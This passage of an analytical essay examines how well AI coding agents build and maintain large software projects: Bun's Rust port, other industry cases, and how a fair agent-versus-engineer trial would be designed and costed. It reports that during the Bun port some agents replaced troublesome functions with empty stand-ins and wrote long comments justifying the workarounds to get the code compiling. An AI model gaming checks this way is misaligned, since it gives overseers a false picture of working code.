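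On the bug chains, the notes and searches increased recorded token use by 42% and running time by 28%. Adding more agents to check the work doesn't guarantee better maintenance. LongHorizon-Harness, which divides the work between a manager, a worker and an auditor, used more than eight times as many recorded tokens as the plain agent, fixed slightly fewer bugs and caused 47 regressions, about twice as many as the agent with StateHarness.

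One bug in sqlglot, a library for translating database queries, shows how the records can help. Both the plain agent and the agent with StateHarness found the cause and made a change that was too broad. The plain agent ran the tests for the reported problem, saw them pass and stopped, leaving ten regressions. The agent with StateHarness had a record that related tests had passed earlier, and instructions to run them again. One now failed, so the agent replaced the broad change with a narrower one that broke nothing.

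An agent can record a problem and still not act on it. In another task, the agent had to reproduce a method for compressing data, and its results didn't match the required figures. It wrote down the mismatch, noted that the program might need more adjustment, and ended the session without adjusting it.

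## What happened in large projects built or rewritten by agents

On a real project, users run into mismatches like that one, so somebody usually has to go back to them. Benchmarks end too early to show how that later work turns out. But over the past year or so, companies have used agents to build or rewrite several very large programs. Five questions apply to each: who set the goal, what oracle the agents had, how much people steered them, what the work cost, and what state the software was in months later.

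The best-documented case is Bun, a toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs that gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and led its rewrite, works for Anthropic and used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. Most figures therefore come from a company that sells the model, although Bun's code is public and outsiders have checked some of the figures.

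### Why Bun changed languages

Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun kept leaking memory and sometimes crashed. Most of its code was written in Zig, where programmers have to release each piece of memory themselves. If they forget, the program slowly uses more and more memory, and if they release the same piece twice, it may crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

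Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thought a small team would need a year to rewrite them, with no new features or bug fixes in the meantime, so he had never seriously considered a rewrite. He decided to spend a week finding out whether Claude could do it.

He asked for a mechanical translation that kept the same architecture and behaviour, even if the result looked more like Zig than good Rust. The agents could compare each new file with the old one. They also had Bun's test suite, which makes nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. The test suite was written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so it worked on the Rust version without changes.

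### How 64 agents did the port

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, because Rust requires this information and the Zig code didn't include it. Two other agents reviewed each answer, and Sumner read over the results. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

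For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it for faults, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case, they found code that set a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the library would have kept using the freed memory.

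At the busiest point, 64 agents were producing about 1,300 lines a minute, and none of the code worked yet. The compiler eventually reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Once Bun could start, they turned to the tests and cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, and merged the change, which added more than a million lines.

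The agents did not need approval for each step, but Sumner watched them for most of the 11 days. Early on, agents sharing a folder undid each other's work with Git commands, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked them to make everything compile, some replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. In each case he changed the instructions and let the agents redo the work.

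He was also unusually well placed to notice such things because he had written the first version of Bun himself in a year. In Naur's terms, he already had the theory of the program when he supervised the port. Keeping the old architecture helped the rest of the team too, because anyone who understood the Zig code could follow the Rust. The port is therefore good evidence of what agents can do for an expert maintainer, but much weaker evidence of what they can do when they take over a program nobody understands.

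### Faults that passed every test

By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions from the port. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one check in Bun's Zig code called a function that also added a file to a list. Rust leaves the equivalent check, including the function call, out of the version that users receive, so Bun stopped adding the file, and some web pages failed to update while a developer was editing them. The fault didn't appear in the version that Bun's developers normally test.

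Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent used 64 as a temporary size for a block of memory and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real size, which was 2,048. Nobody made the change, so Bun could store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley (2026), questions whether the tests were good enough to justify merging the rewrite. He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests could catch every mistake in a million new lines. He also calls the new code unreviewed. Agents had in fact reviewed every line, and Sumner had read a lot of it, but no person had read it all.

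The tests missed all 19 regressions, which supports Kelley. But Sumner also had the Rust compiler, which can reject many of the memory faults that appear only with unusual timing. Bun's tests were worse at finding these than at finding wrong answers. The compiler can't reject them everywhere, because about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its rules. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, takes the number of these blocks as a sign that the port missed its main purpose. Sumner replies that most are single lines, typically connecting Bun to its C and C++ libraries, and that the team will reduce them over time. Even this small share may include some of the riskiest code, because many of Bun's old memory faults arose at the boundary between JavaScript's memory and memory that the program manages itself.

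*The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as careful engineering, citing the written guide, the three-file trial, the reviewers and the stages of testing. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Sumner just typed a one-sentence prompt and trusted the result, but it doesn't answer Kelley's question about what the tests could miss.

Kelley isn't a neutral critic, since he had long disliked Bun's code and was glad to see the project leave Zig. But he admits that AI completed the port, which he hadn't thought it could do.

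### What the $165,000 paid for

At Anthropic's public prices, the agents' work before the merge would have cost about $165,000. They processed about 79 billion tokens. Roughly 92% of those were text the model had already read and could reuse at a lower price, and the agents wrote less than 1%.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 2,000 hours each and $100 an hour, they would have cost $600,000, so the agents cost a little over a quarter as much. But he thinks Bun would never have spent a year that way, and that the realistic alternative was to keep the Zig version and continue fixing its bugs one at a time.

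Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, objects that the $165,000 doesn't seem to cover the machines that run Bun's tests. It also excludes employees' time and everything the agents did after the merge. He suggests that if the work kept costing $10,000 a day, the total would have been close to $800,000 by late July. The daily figure is a guess, and some of the later work went into new features that Bun might have paid for anyway. Still, he is right that spending continued after the merge. Even $165,000, or $15,000 a day for 11 days, is more than many open-source projects could afford.

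Kelley also questions how much Bun gained from the change of language. Sumner reported that the new version was 2% to 5% faster, partly because Rust's tools can optimise Rust, C and C++ code together. Kelley replies that Zig supported the same technique all along. Sumner attributes much of the initial reduction in program size to the old version's overuse of one Zig feature, which Bun could have fixed without leaving Zig.

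We can't compare the Rust rewrite with a version of Bun in which the same agents spent the same money improving the Zig code. Sumner gives one reason to think that approach would have gone less well. The team never merged an earlier attempt to fix a set of memory leaks in Zig, because the changes were harder to trust without automatic clean-up. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version used 609 MB.

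### Fourteen weeks without a release

Bun's last stable release in Zig came out on 12 May, two days before the merge. The next stable release, version 1.4, came out on 20 August. Lockwood found that Bun hadn't gone so long between releases since at least 2022, when the longest gap he identified was six weeks. Sumner had announced 7 July as the release date, and Piirainen lists a series of later promised dates that also passed, the last of them "tomorrow". The stable release came 109 days after the port began, about ten times the 11 days from start to merge that most accounts of the project give.

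By then, people were already using the Rust version, which Anthropic had put into Claude Code on 17 June. Sumner reported that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found the version number 1.4.0 and the names of 563 Rust files in his own installed copy. This is strong evidence that the port worked for the parts of Bun that Claude Code needs, but other programs use other parts.

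Prisma, a database company, tested the preview version on two faults it had run into. In one test, the old version was using more than 900 MB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MB over 4,096 rounds. In the other, a paused machine resumed and the old version could no longer reach its database, but the Rust version recovered. Prisma has no stake in the choice between Rust and Zig, but Sumner chose to quote it because its results were good.

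Meanwhile, Bun's backlog of proposed changes was growing. Its automated account, robobun, had 1,277 open pull requests on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. Lockwood estimated that testing them one after another would take 86 days. Shortly before the release, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests from all sources, compared with 441 for React, a widely used web library. In the previous month, robobun had made 15,800 commits, or saved changes, and Sumner had made 790. Sumner said that most of Bun's pull requests now came from Claude prompting Claude, whereas six months earlier people had written the prompts.

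The backlog shows that agents could propose changes much faster than the project could accept or reject them. A proposal that nobody has judged is of little use to Bun's users, however easy it was to write. The backlog doesn't prove that the code was getting worse, since some of the pull requests may have been duplicates or small improvements that nobody urgently needed.

### After version 1.4

*Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), the release announcement, lists more than 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 additional passing tests from Node.js, the older and more widely used program that Bun imitates. It covers everything since version 1.3.0, so some of those improvements came before the port. It also reports that Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. That drop came from changes to how Bun manages memory, most of which had little to do with Rust.

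エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a post on a Japanese programming blog, describes four things that broke when a small server and a file-processing script moved to Bun 1.4.4 in November. One function had disappeared because the new Bun follows a version of Node.js that no longer has it. Bun also failed to start because a word in its settings file lacked quotation marks. A third change affected programs that release memory belonging to outside libraries.

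The fourth problem was easier to overlook because it produced no error message. When a program requested waiting data, the old Bun returned everything at once, but the new one returned only the first piece, so a program that made a single request would lose the rest. The blogger fixed all four problems with small edits.

These were deliberate changes, not translation mistakes. Bun's developers wanted to match Node.js more closely or apply stricter rules, and the announcement warns users about many such changes. But the port is harder to judge from outside because the same upgrade included the code in its new language, months of new features and a long list of deliberate changes.

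Releases have since become frequent again. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 more fixed issues in October and a new tool for finding type errors in TypeScript programs. The tool is a port of an existing one and passes all 51,210 official tests. Because tests alone weren't enough for such a complex program, the team also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the two tools' error messages.

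By the end of October, Bun had reached version 1.4.4. Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, reports that the software company Trigger.dev had moved its Bun service to that version and removed Node.js from it altogether. So about half a year after the port, Bun had outside users, regular releases and new features. In a comment that Willison quotes, the programmer Paul Dix says that people who dismiss the port because it had an oracle are "selling this entire thing short", because the agents kept refining the program for months afterwards. Those months are better evidence about maintenance than the 11 days, although Sumner and other people who knew Bun well were involved throughout.

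### GitHub's Copilot software

GitHub similarly rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, a November 2026 article in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the rebuild produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work with agents. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

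GitHub's rebuild cost about 15 cents a line, compared with about 21 cents for Bun's roughly 780,000 lines of Rust. Two projects at different companies, each with one engineer in charge, reached a similar size at a similar cost, so Bun is less likely to have been a fluke. However, both companies sell coding agents, and GitHub's engineer had an existing product to work from. The rebuild is too recent for anyone to know how easily GitHub will be able to change the new code a year from now.

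### A compiler and a browser

Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's web browser were new programs, although people had built many programs like them. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that he had set 16 agents to write the compiler in Rust without internet access. Over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

Carlini mostly left the agents alone but put a lot of effort into their tests. At one point, the agents were all trying to compile the Linux operating system, and they kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. He then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of Linux's files, chosen at random, and had the agents' compiler handle the rest. Because GCC's output could be trusted, a failure meant that the agents' compiler had mishandled at least one of its files, so each agent could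 look for a different bug.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux for three kinds of processor, so Gorman's statement that it "didn't work" is too strong. But it needed GCC for a small part of the build on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimisation turned off. Carlini also found that new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. He tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but only partly succeeded. Doubters predict this sort of trouble, though Anthropic has replaced the model he used several times since.

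Lin reports that Cursor's agents worked on their browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. They had the written standards for web pages but no single program whose output they had to match exactly. Programmers who downloaded the code soon complained that it didn't compile, and Cursor fixed it within days. Willison then got the browser running and found that it could display real web pages, with obvious flaws. It was still well short of a browser that people could rely on.

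Lockwood noticed in July that neither project's public code had changed for months. The companies may have stopped because they were testing what agents could do and nobody needed another compiler or browser, not because the agents had made the code impossible to maintain. Either way, neither project shows how agents would have maintained such a program once it had users.

### Products that agents write from day to day

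In February 2026, Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI described a project closer to ordinary product development. A team had spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. Codex had written about a million lines, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers, and later seven, had merged about 1,500 pull requests. The product had daily users inside the company, and Lopopolo estimated that the work had taken about a tenth as long as it would have by hand.

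The engineers decided what to build, turned requests into instructions and set strict architectural rules, which automatic checks enforced. Even so, Codex copied bad patterns it found in the code, as Horthy says agents do. At first, the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It then wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents regularly search the code for violations and propose fixes. Lopopolo reported that this worked better, but did not claim to know whether the design would stay coherent over years.

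OpenAI's project is some of the best evidence that agents can write all of a growing product's code, because the requirements changed as people used it. It is weaker evidence that agents can replace engineers, because the team had been spending a fifth of its week repairing the agents' code, and the rules that later reduced that work depended on the engineers' judgement. OpenAI also compared the project with its own estimate of how long people would have taken, not with a second team.

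HumanLayer had a worse experience. It left a codebase to unattended agents and eventually abandoned it. How closely people watched the architecture could plausibly explain the different results. But the companies also used different models on different products, and two cases are too few to separate those explanations.

The longest record comes from .NET, Microsoft's widely used software platform, where agents are only contributors. Microsoft began using GitHub's Copilot coding agent on it in May 2025. The main codebase has millions of lines, and a mistake in it can affect many programs. Over ten months the agent opened 878 pull requests there, about three a day, and the team merged 535 (61%). Microsoft stresses that its engineers kept full ownership of everything they released. People can still consider each proposal at that pace, which is much harder when the backlog grows by 67 a day,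 as it did at Bun. These figures show that agents can contribute usefully to a demanding project for most of a year, but they don't show that agents could run it.

### Why ports flatter agents

The most impressive of these results are ports and rebuilds. Such work suits agents unusually well because, as with the online shop's payment system, they can learn nearly everything the new program should do from the old one.

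A port is also easy to divide. Sumner's agents could translate most of Bun's 1,448 files separately, since each file had an original beside it and the written guide kept the results consistent. The whole port would have taken a team a year, but much of it consisted of many small tasks, and success at those is weak evidence that agents can handle a long series of decisions in which each depends on the last. Getting the translated parts to work together was harder, but by then the agents had the compiler and the tests to guide them.

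Agents that translate existing software also inherit a design that people have tested in use. Developers had been adding features to Bun's architecture for years before any agent translated it. An agent building a new product has to decide how to organize the code before anyone knows which features people will request later. In MirrorCode, agents had to choose an internal design, but they knew exactly what the finished program should do.

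Ports also make agents look better against engineers than other work would. People are slow at translating half a million lines of code, and companies rarely ask them to, because the work is tedious and users gain nothing while it is under way. An agent can be several times cheaper than a team at this job without being any better at deciding what to build.

A port is still not trivial. Sumner's agents had to work out facts about memory that were not explicit in the Zig code, and code that looked identical in both languages still caused faults.

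### Which projects people hear about

Companies choose which projects to describe. Anthropic, GitHub, OpenAI and Cursor all sell coding agents, so they have more reason to publicise a success than an abandoned rewrite. HumanLayer sells tools that keep engineers involved, so the failure it reported also suits its business. Companies that don't sell such tools may not publish their results at all.

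Suppose that a share s of such projects succeed, and that a company is r times as likely to publish a success as a failure. Then

share of successes among published projects = rs / (rs + 1 − s)

If only 20% of projects succeed but companies publish successes ten times as often as failures, about 71% of published projects will be successes. Nobody knows the real success rate or how publication rates differ between successes and failures, so the number of success stories is a poor guide to how often such projects work.

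Companies also tend to announce a project when the tests pass or the first version runs, before anyone has used or maintained the code for long. Sumner's account came out eight weeks after the merge and six weeks before the stable release. Outsiders could follow what happened next because Bun's code, backlog and releases are public, which is rarely true of a company's internal software.

A selected case can still prove that something is possible. Bun shows that agents under close supervision can port a very large program that then stays in use. The table shows how far the five questions can be answered for each project. A dash means there is no reliable figure or description.

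| Project | Who set the goal | Oracle | How much people steered | Reported AI cost | State of the software later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun's port to Rust | Its creator | The Zig code and a large test suite | One expert watched for most of 11 days, and staff continued afterwards | $165,000 before the merge | In wide use with regular releases after about six months |
| GitHub's Copilot software | GitHub | The existing product | One engineer led, with a team's support | About $120,000 | Too early to tell |
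| Anthropic's C compiler | One researcher | Test suites and GCC | Little, apart from designing the tests | Just under $20,000 | No public changes for months by July |
| Cursor's browser | Cursor | Written web standards | Little during the run | – | No public changes for months by July |
| OpenAI's internal product | Its engineers and users | None for the product as a whole | Three to seven engineers, throughout | – | In daily use after five months |
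| HumanLayer's codebase | HumanLayer | – | Little, since agents worked unattended | – | Abandoned |
| Copilot's changes to .NET | Microsoft's engineers | Existing tests and human review | Engineers kept full ownership | – | Still under its human team after ten months |

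## What a fair test would require

Microsoft's engineers and the Copilot agent worked on .NET side by side, but nobody gave them the same jobs and compared the results. A fair test would give agents and engineers the same projects and keep both working long enough for their early decisions to help or hurt them. Several design choices could determine the result in advance, so the people running the test should publish them before any work starts.

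### Which engineers to compare with

METR based its time horizons on how long tasks took people who were new to the code, but maintainers can be many times faster on code they know. A test therefore favours agents if the engineers are newcomers and favours the engineers if they are maintainers. Having both sides build a new product is fairer, because neither knows the code at the start and the engineers who stay become its maintainers. But such a test leaves out the work of taking over an old program, which is a large part of many engineers' jobs.

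The hardest comparison for an agent is with an engineer who uses agents. That engineer could give every request to the same agent and submit its work unchanged, so they should do at least about as well as the agent alone unless they interfere. Suppose that on the same budget an agent completes 60 requests acceptably, an engineer without AI completes 55, and an engineer with agents completes 90. The agent has matched the engineer without AI, but a company that dismissed the engineer who uses agents and kept only the agent would complete a third fewer requests.

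A company deciding whether it still needs engineers should compare agents alone with engineers who use agents. Comparing agents with unaided engineers is a better test of whether agents have reached human skill, but recruiting those engineers has become harder because more programmers now object to working without AI.

### Equal money or equal time

Giving both sides the same six weeks favours agents, because a company can run a hundred of them at once. Equal money removes that advantage, but then the size of the budget matters. In a review of ways to compare agents with people, METR (2026) treats each side's score as a function of what it spends. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the person's, then

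expenditure horizon = largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

METR thinks that on most tasks today agents improve quickly and then level off, while people start slowly and keep improving. With a budget of $500 each, an agent might build a working checkout page for the shop while an engineer had done little more than work out the requirements. With $90,000 each, the engineer might build the better shop. Agents therefore compare better with people on small budgets than on large ones, so the test should record scores at several levels of spending. METR's first results with this measure came from the contest to train a small language model quickly, and The Decoder called them underwhelming.

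The spending should include all costs, including those of the machines that run experiments and tests. METR also recommends telling both sides their budget and how they will be scored, because people plan differently for a week than for a day. Without a spending limit, a test could become misleading over time. Ord points out that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can do, agents become less competitive with people even while their time horizons rise.

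### How much help an agent may have

Engineers ask customers what they want, so agents should be able to do the same. A fair test would give both sides a customer who answers questions about what the product should do but never about how to build it. Banning questions would turn the test into one of guessing what vague instructions mean.

Researchers should log any other help and charge it to the agents' budget. But the cost of help is a poor guide to its importance. An expert who checked in for ten minutes each working day would spend about 21 hours over six months, which costs less than $2,000 at $90 an hour, and could veto every bad design. Researchers should therefore record what each intervention changed, and run some projects without an expert. Otherwise the expert might be responsible for a success, as Gorman suspects is the case in many stories about long unattended runs.

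### Private code and changing requests

Public projects favour agents, which may have seen the code or the answers in training. Private code removes most of that advantage, but an old private program favours the engineers who maintain it. A new private product is fairer to both. Both will know in general how online shops and login pages work, and there is no reason to prevent either from using that knowledge.

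A fixed specification also favours agents, since they can turn it into tests on the first day. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that goals in real workplaces often change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. To reproduce changing goals, researchers could write the later requests in advance and keep them sealed until they are due. Some should contradict earlier requests, and a few should be bad ideas that a good engineer would question, such as adding a fifth way to log in to the shop.

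The people who write the requests can bias the result without meaning to. A team that works without AI will list the jobs that were worth doing when programming was expensive, while a team that relies on agents will list more of the large, tedious jobs that suit agents. The test could take half its requests from each kind of team.

### Hidden tests and blind reviewers

Hidden tests alone would favour agents, because maintainers reject many changes that pass them. Review alone could favour either side. One reviewer may dislike AI and mark down code that looks machine-written, while another may be impressed by tidy comments and miss a serious bug, such as lost orders. A fair test needs both hidden tests and reviewers who don't know who wrote the code. Researchers would have to remove names and commit history, and run the same formatting tool on both versions. They could also ask reviewers to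 guess who wrote each version, and check whether the guesses correlated with the verdicts.

Replacing the reviewers with a model would save a lot of money, but the model could misjudge the agents being tested. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automatic judge for digital work such as floor plans and 3D models. The judge opened each piece of work as a client would and decided whether a client would accept it. The researchers adjusted its threshold to match the 3.3% acceptance rate that people had given four earlier models. It then accepted far too much work from two newer models it had never seen.

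### Living with earlier decisions

The agent and the engineers should each start every request from their own earlier work. If researchers replaced the agent's code with a clean version before each request, the agent would never have to work around its own shortcuts. Pan and colleagues ran the same tasks from an agent's own code and from clean code, and found that the starting point matters. Replacing the engineers' code would be unfair to them, because they could no longer use what they knew about how they had built it.

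The test also has to continue after the first release. Bun's port passed every test before the merge, and the 19 regressions were found afterwards. A side that knows the test ends at delivery has no reason to write useful documentation or keep the design simple.

How long the test should run depends on which claim is being tested. Horthy expects damage after about twenty sessions, which a few months of requests would easily cover. Naur's compiler took about ten years to become useless, and a test that long would cost too much. A six-month test could disprove a quick collapse but would provide little evidence about slow decay.

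### What to measure

One side may be cheaper and the other more dependable, and a single score would hide that difference. These four outcomes cover most of what a company would care about after the first release.

| Outcome | Unit | How to count it | How a side could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressions | Faults per release | Count everything that worked in the last release and fails in the new one | Releasing tiny changes often, so both sides need the same release dates |
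| Time to restore service | Hours | Measure from the first failed customer request until customers can use the product again | Hiding the failure, so researchers need their own monitoring |
| Cost per accepted change | Dollars | Divide all spending, including rejected attempts, by the number of listed requests that reviewers accept | Splitting one change into several, so the list of requests has to be fixed |
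| Handover | Hours per change, and share accepted | Have new engineers modify both codebases | Leaving clues about the author |

Serious failures are rare, so a product may not have one in six months. Researchers could cause the same faults for the agents and the engineers, for example by filling a disk or cutting off replies from the payment company, and time how long each group takes to deal with them.

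Cost per accepted change can be misleading on its own. If agents complete 24 of 40 requests for $30,000 and engineers complete 36 for $90,000, an accepted change costs $1,250 from the agents and $2,500 from the engineers. The agents cost half as much per change, but they leave 16 requests undone instead of four, and one of those might be the new security rule.

The handover test is the most direct way to find out whether code has become hard to change. Twelve engineers who have seen neither codebase could each make one change to the agents' version of the shop and a different change to the engineers' version. Half would begin with each version, and the researchers would swap which change goes with which codebase. Because each engineer works on both versions, a fast programmer can't make one look better. If each change takes an eight-hour day, the test needs 192 hours of work, or about $17,000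 at $90 an hour. Repeating it for dozens of projects would be too expensive, but researchers could test a few chosen at random.

A handover favours agents in one respect, because it removes the engineers who built the shop, and they may understand it far better than their documents show. Naur would consider both programs dead once their builders had left. A fair test should therefore include a handover in addition to the months of maintenance by the original builders.

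### One design worked through

Suppose each project is a small online product that would take one engineer six months. The engineer releases it after two months, then spends four months handling sealed requests and fixing planted faults. The researchers define success beforehand, for example as reviewers accepting the work on at least 80% of the requests and no failure lasting more than a day. Suppose engineers succeed on 80% of such projects and agents on 50%.

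The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which statisticians call the power of the test. They also want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if none exists. The number of projects needed on each side is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p is their average, here 65%. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives 38.4, so each side needs 39 projects. At an assumed $15,000 a month, six months of an engineer's time costs $90,000, and 39 projects cost about $3.5 million. The agents could spend as much again under an equal-money rule, and the researchers still have to pay for tests, customers, reviewers and handovers.

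Cutting the number of projects to ten a side would reduce the engineers' cost to $900,000, but the test would detect the difference only about 28% of the time. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 80% versus 70%, would require about 290 projects a side, and the engineers alone would cost around $26 million.

Showing that agents match engineers is also more expensive than showing that they don't. A small test may find no difference only because it missed one. The researchers would have to choose a margin, such as ten percentage points, and show that agents trail engineers by no more than that. If both have a true success rate of 80%, this takes about 200 projects a side for the same power at a one-sided 5% significance level, and the engineers' pay would be about $18 million.

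Even a clear result might not settle whether a company should choose agents or engineers. METR's review describes a measure that divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. An engineer who costs $90,000 and succeeds 80% of the time costs $112,500 per success. An agent that costs $20,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $40,000 per success. The agent looks much cheaper, but the measure has the usual problems with repeated attempts, and it also assumes that a failure does no damage. A shop that loses its customers' orders can't just start again. METR also says that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%.

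Agents would also change during the test. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will roughly triple in six months, and a test limited to the first model would evaluate one that companies no longer used. Letting the agents' side switch models, as a company would, makes the result more useful but harder to attribute to any particular model.

Finding skilled engineers for a long test could be as difficult as paying them. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks of several weeks, because they would have to leave their jobs. A six-month project is more than six times as long as the 160-hour task, and the people willing to take one might not be typical of skilled engineers.

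### Cheaper designs

Having both sides do the same 39 projects adds no cost and lets researchers compare the results pair by pair. This can reduce the number of projects needed if the same projects tend to be hard for both sides. For example, if engineers succeed on almost every project that agents complete, so that only 2% of pairs are successes for the agents alone, about 28 pairs are enough, and the engineers' cost falls to $2.5 million. If the two sides' successes are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of projects needed.

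Partial scores would reduce the cost further, because a pass or fail result discards most of the information about how well a project went. Suppose each product gets a score out of 100, scores typically vary by 25 points, and researchers want to detect a gap of 20. They would need about 25 projects per side if the two sides worked on different projects. If both sides did the same projects and their scores had a correlation of 0.6, about 12 projects would be enough, and the engineers would cost $1.1 million. A product that scores 70 may still be useless to its owner, so the researchers should also report how many products a customer would accept.

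A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a much smaller experiment. Researchers would estimate how long 50 tasks would have taken an engineer in 2022, then time people doing them with the latest agents, rotating engineers among the tasks. If the tasks take about an hour each with AI, testing a new model would cost about $10,000, or perhaps ten times that with experts in a valuable field. The experiment is cheap enough to repeat for every new model, but tasks this short can't show what happens to a codebase over months.

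Another way to save is to estimate how long engineers would take instead of hiring them. Epoch AI had three models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into the code of Codex, OpenAI's agent. It found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work. The method adapts one by Amy Deng of METR. According to METR's *Notes*, Deng had studied 5,305 records of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code. With this method, nobody has to give up AI or redo old work. But the models estimate the time needed to reproduce a finished change, and an engineer might have made a smaller change or none.

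### METR's trials with working programmers

METR has run the most careful experiments with real engineers, though it measured how much AI helps them, not whether AI can match them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI on.

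Choosing the tasks first matters, because AI can inflate looser measures of output. When the programmers could use it, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take. METR measured time instead:

change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be a little harder, and METR used the programmers' predictions to correct for that. A test with only 39 projects in each group would need a similar measure of difficulty.

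Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists and machine-learning experts predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed it had saved them 20% of their time, which is a good reason not to rely on surveys. METR found some evidence that AI helped programmers least on the work they knew best. The programmers accepted less than 44% of what the models produced, and most reported making major changes to clean it up.

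An earlier trial gave nearly the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The two trials used different tools, so familiarity with the code can't explain the whole contrast, but the results show how much the choice of people and tasks can affect the outcome.

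METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

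Those figures are probably too low, because the study missed the people AI helps most and the tasks it helps with most. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

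Agents also made time harder to measure. Programmers often did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. Some wrote different amounts of documentation or tests depending on whether they had AI. METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of the missing gains in the tasks METR did get. AI cut the time by 6% across the whole sample and by 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected to go much faster with AI. This fits METR's account, since programmers held back tasks of this sort, but the result can't show how large the gains on the missing tasks were.

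In its next attempt, METR didn't ask anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which trains a model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

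A fixed task stops participants from choosing work that suits AI, and counting only their active hours avoids the problem of agents working in the background. But the result compares two models with each other, not with an unaided engineer. Program speed is also easy to measure, and METR presents the work as a test of the method.

### Why helping engineers differs from replacing them

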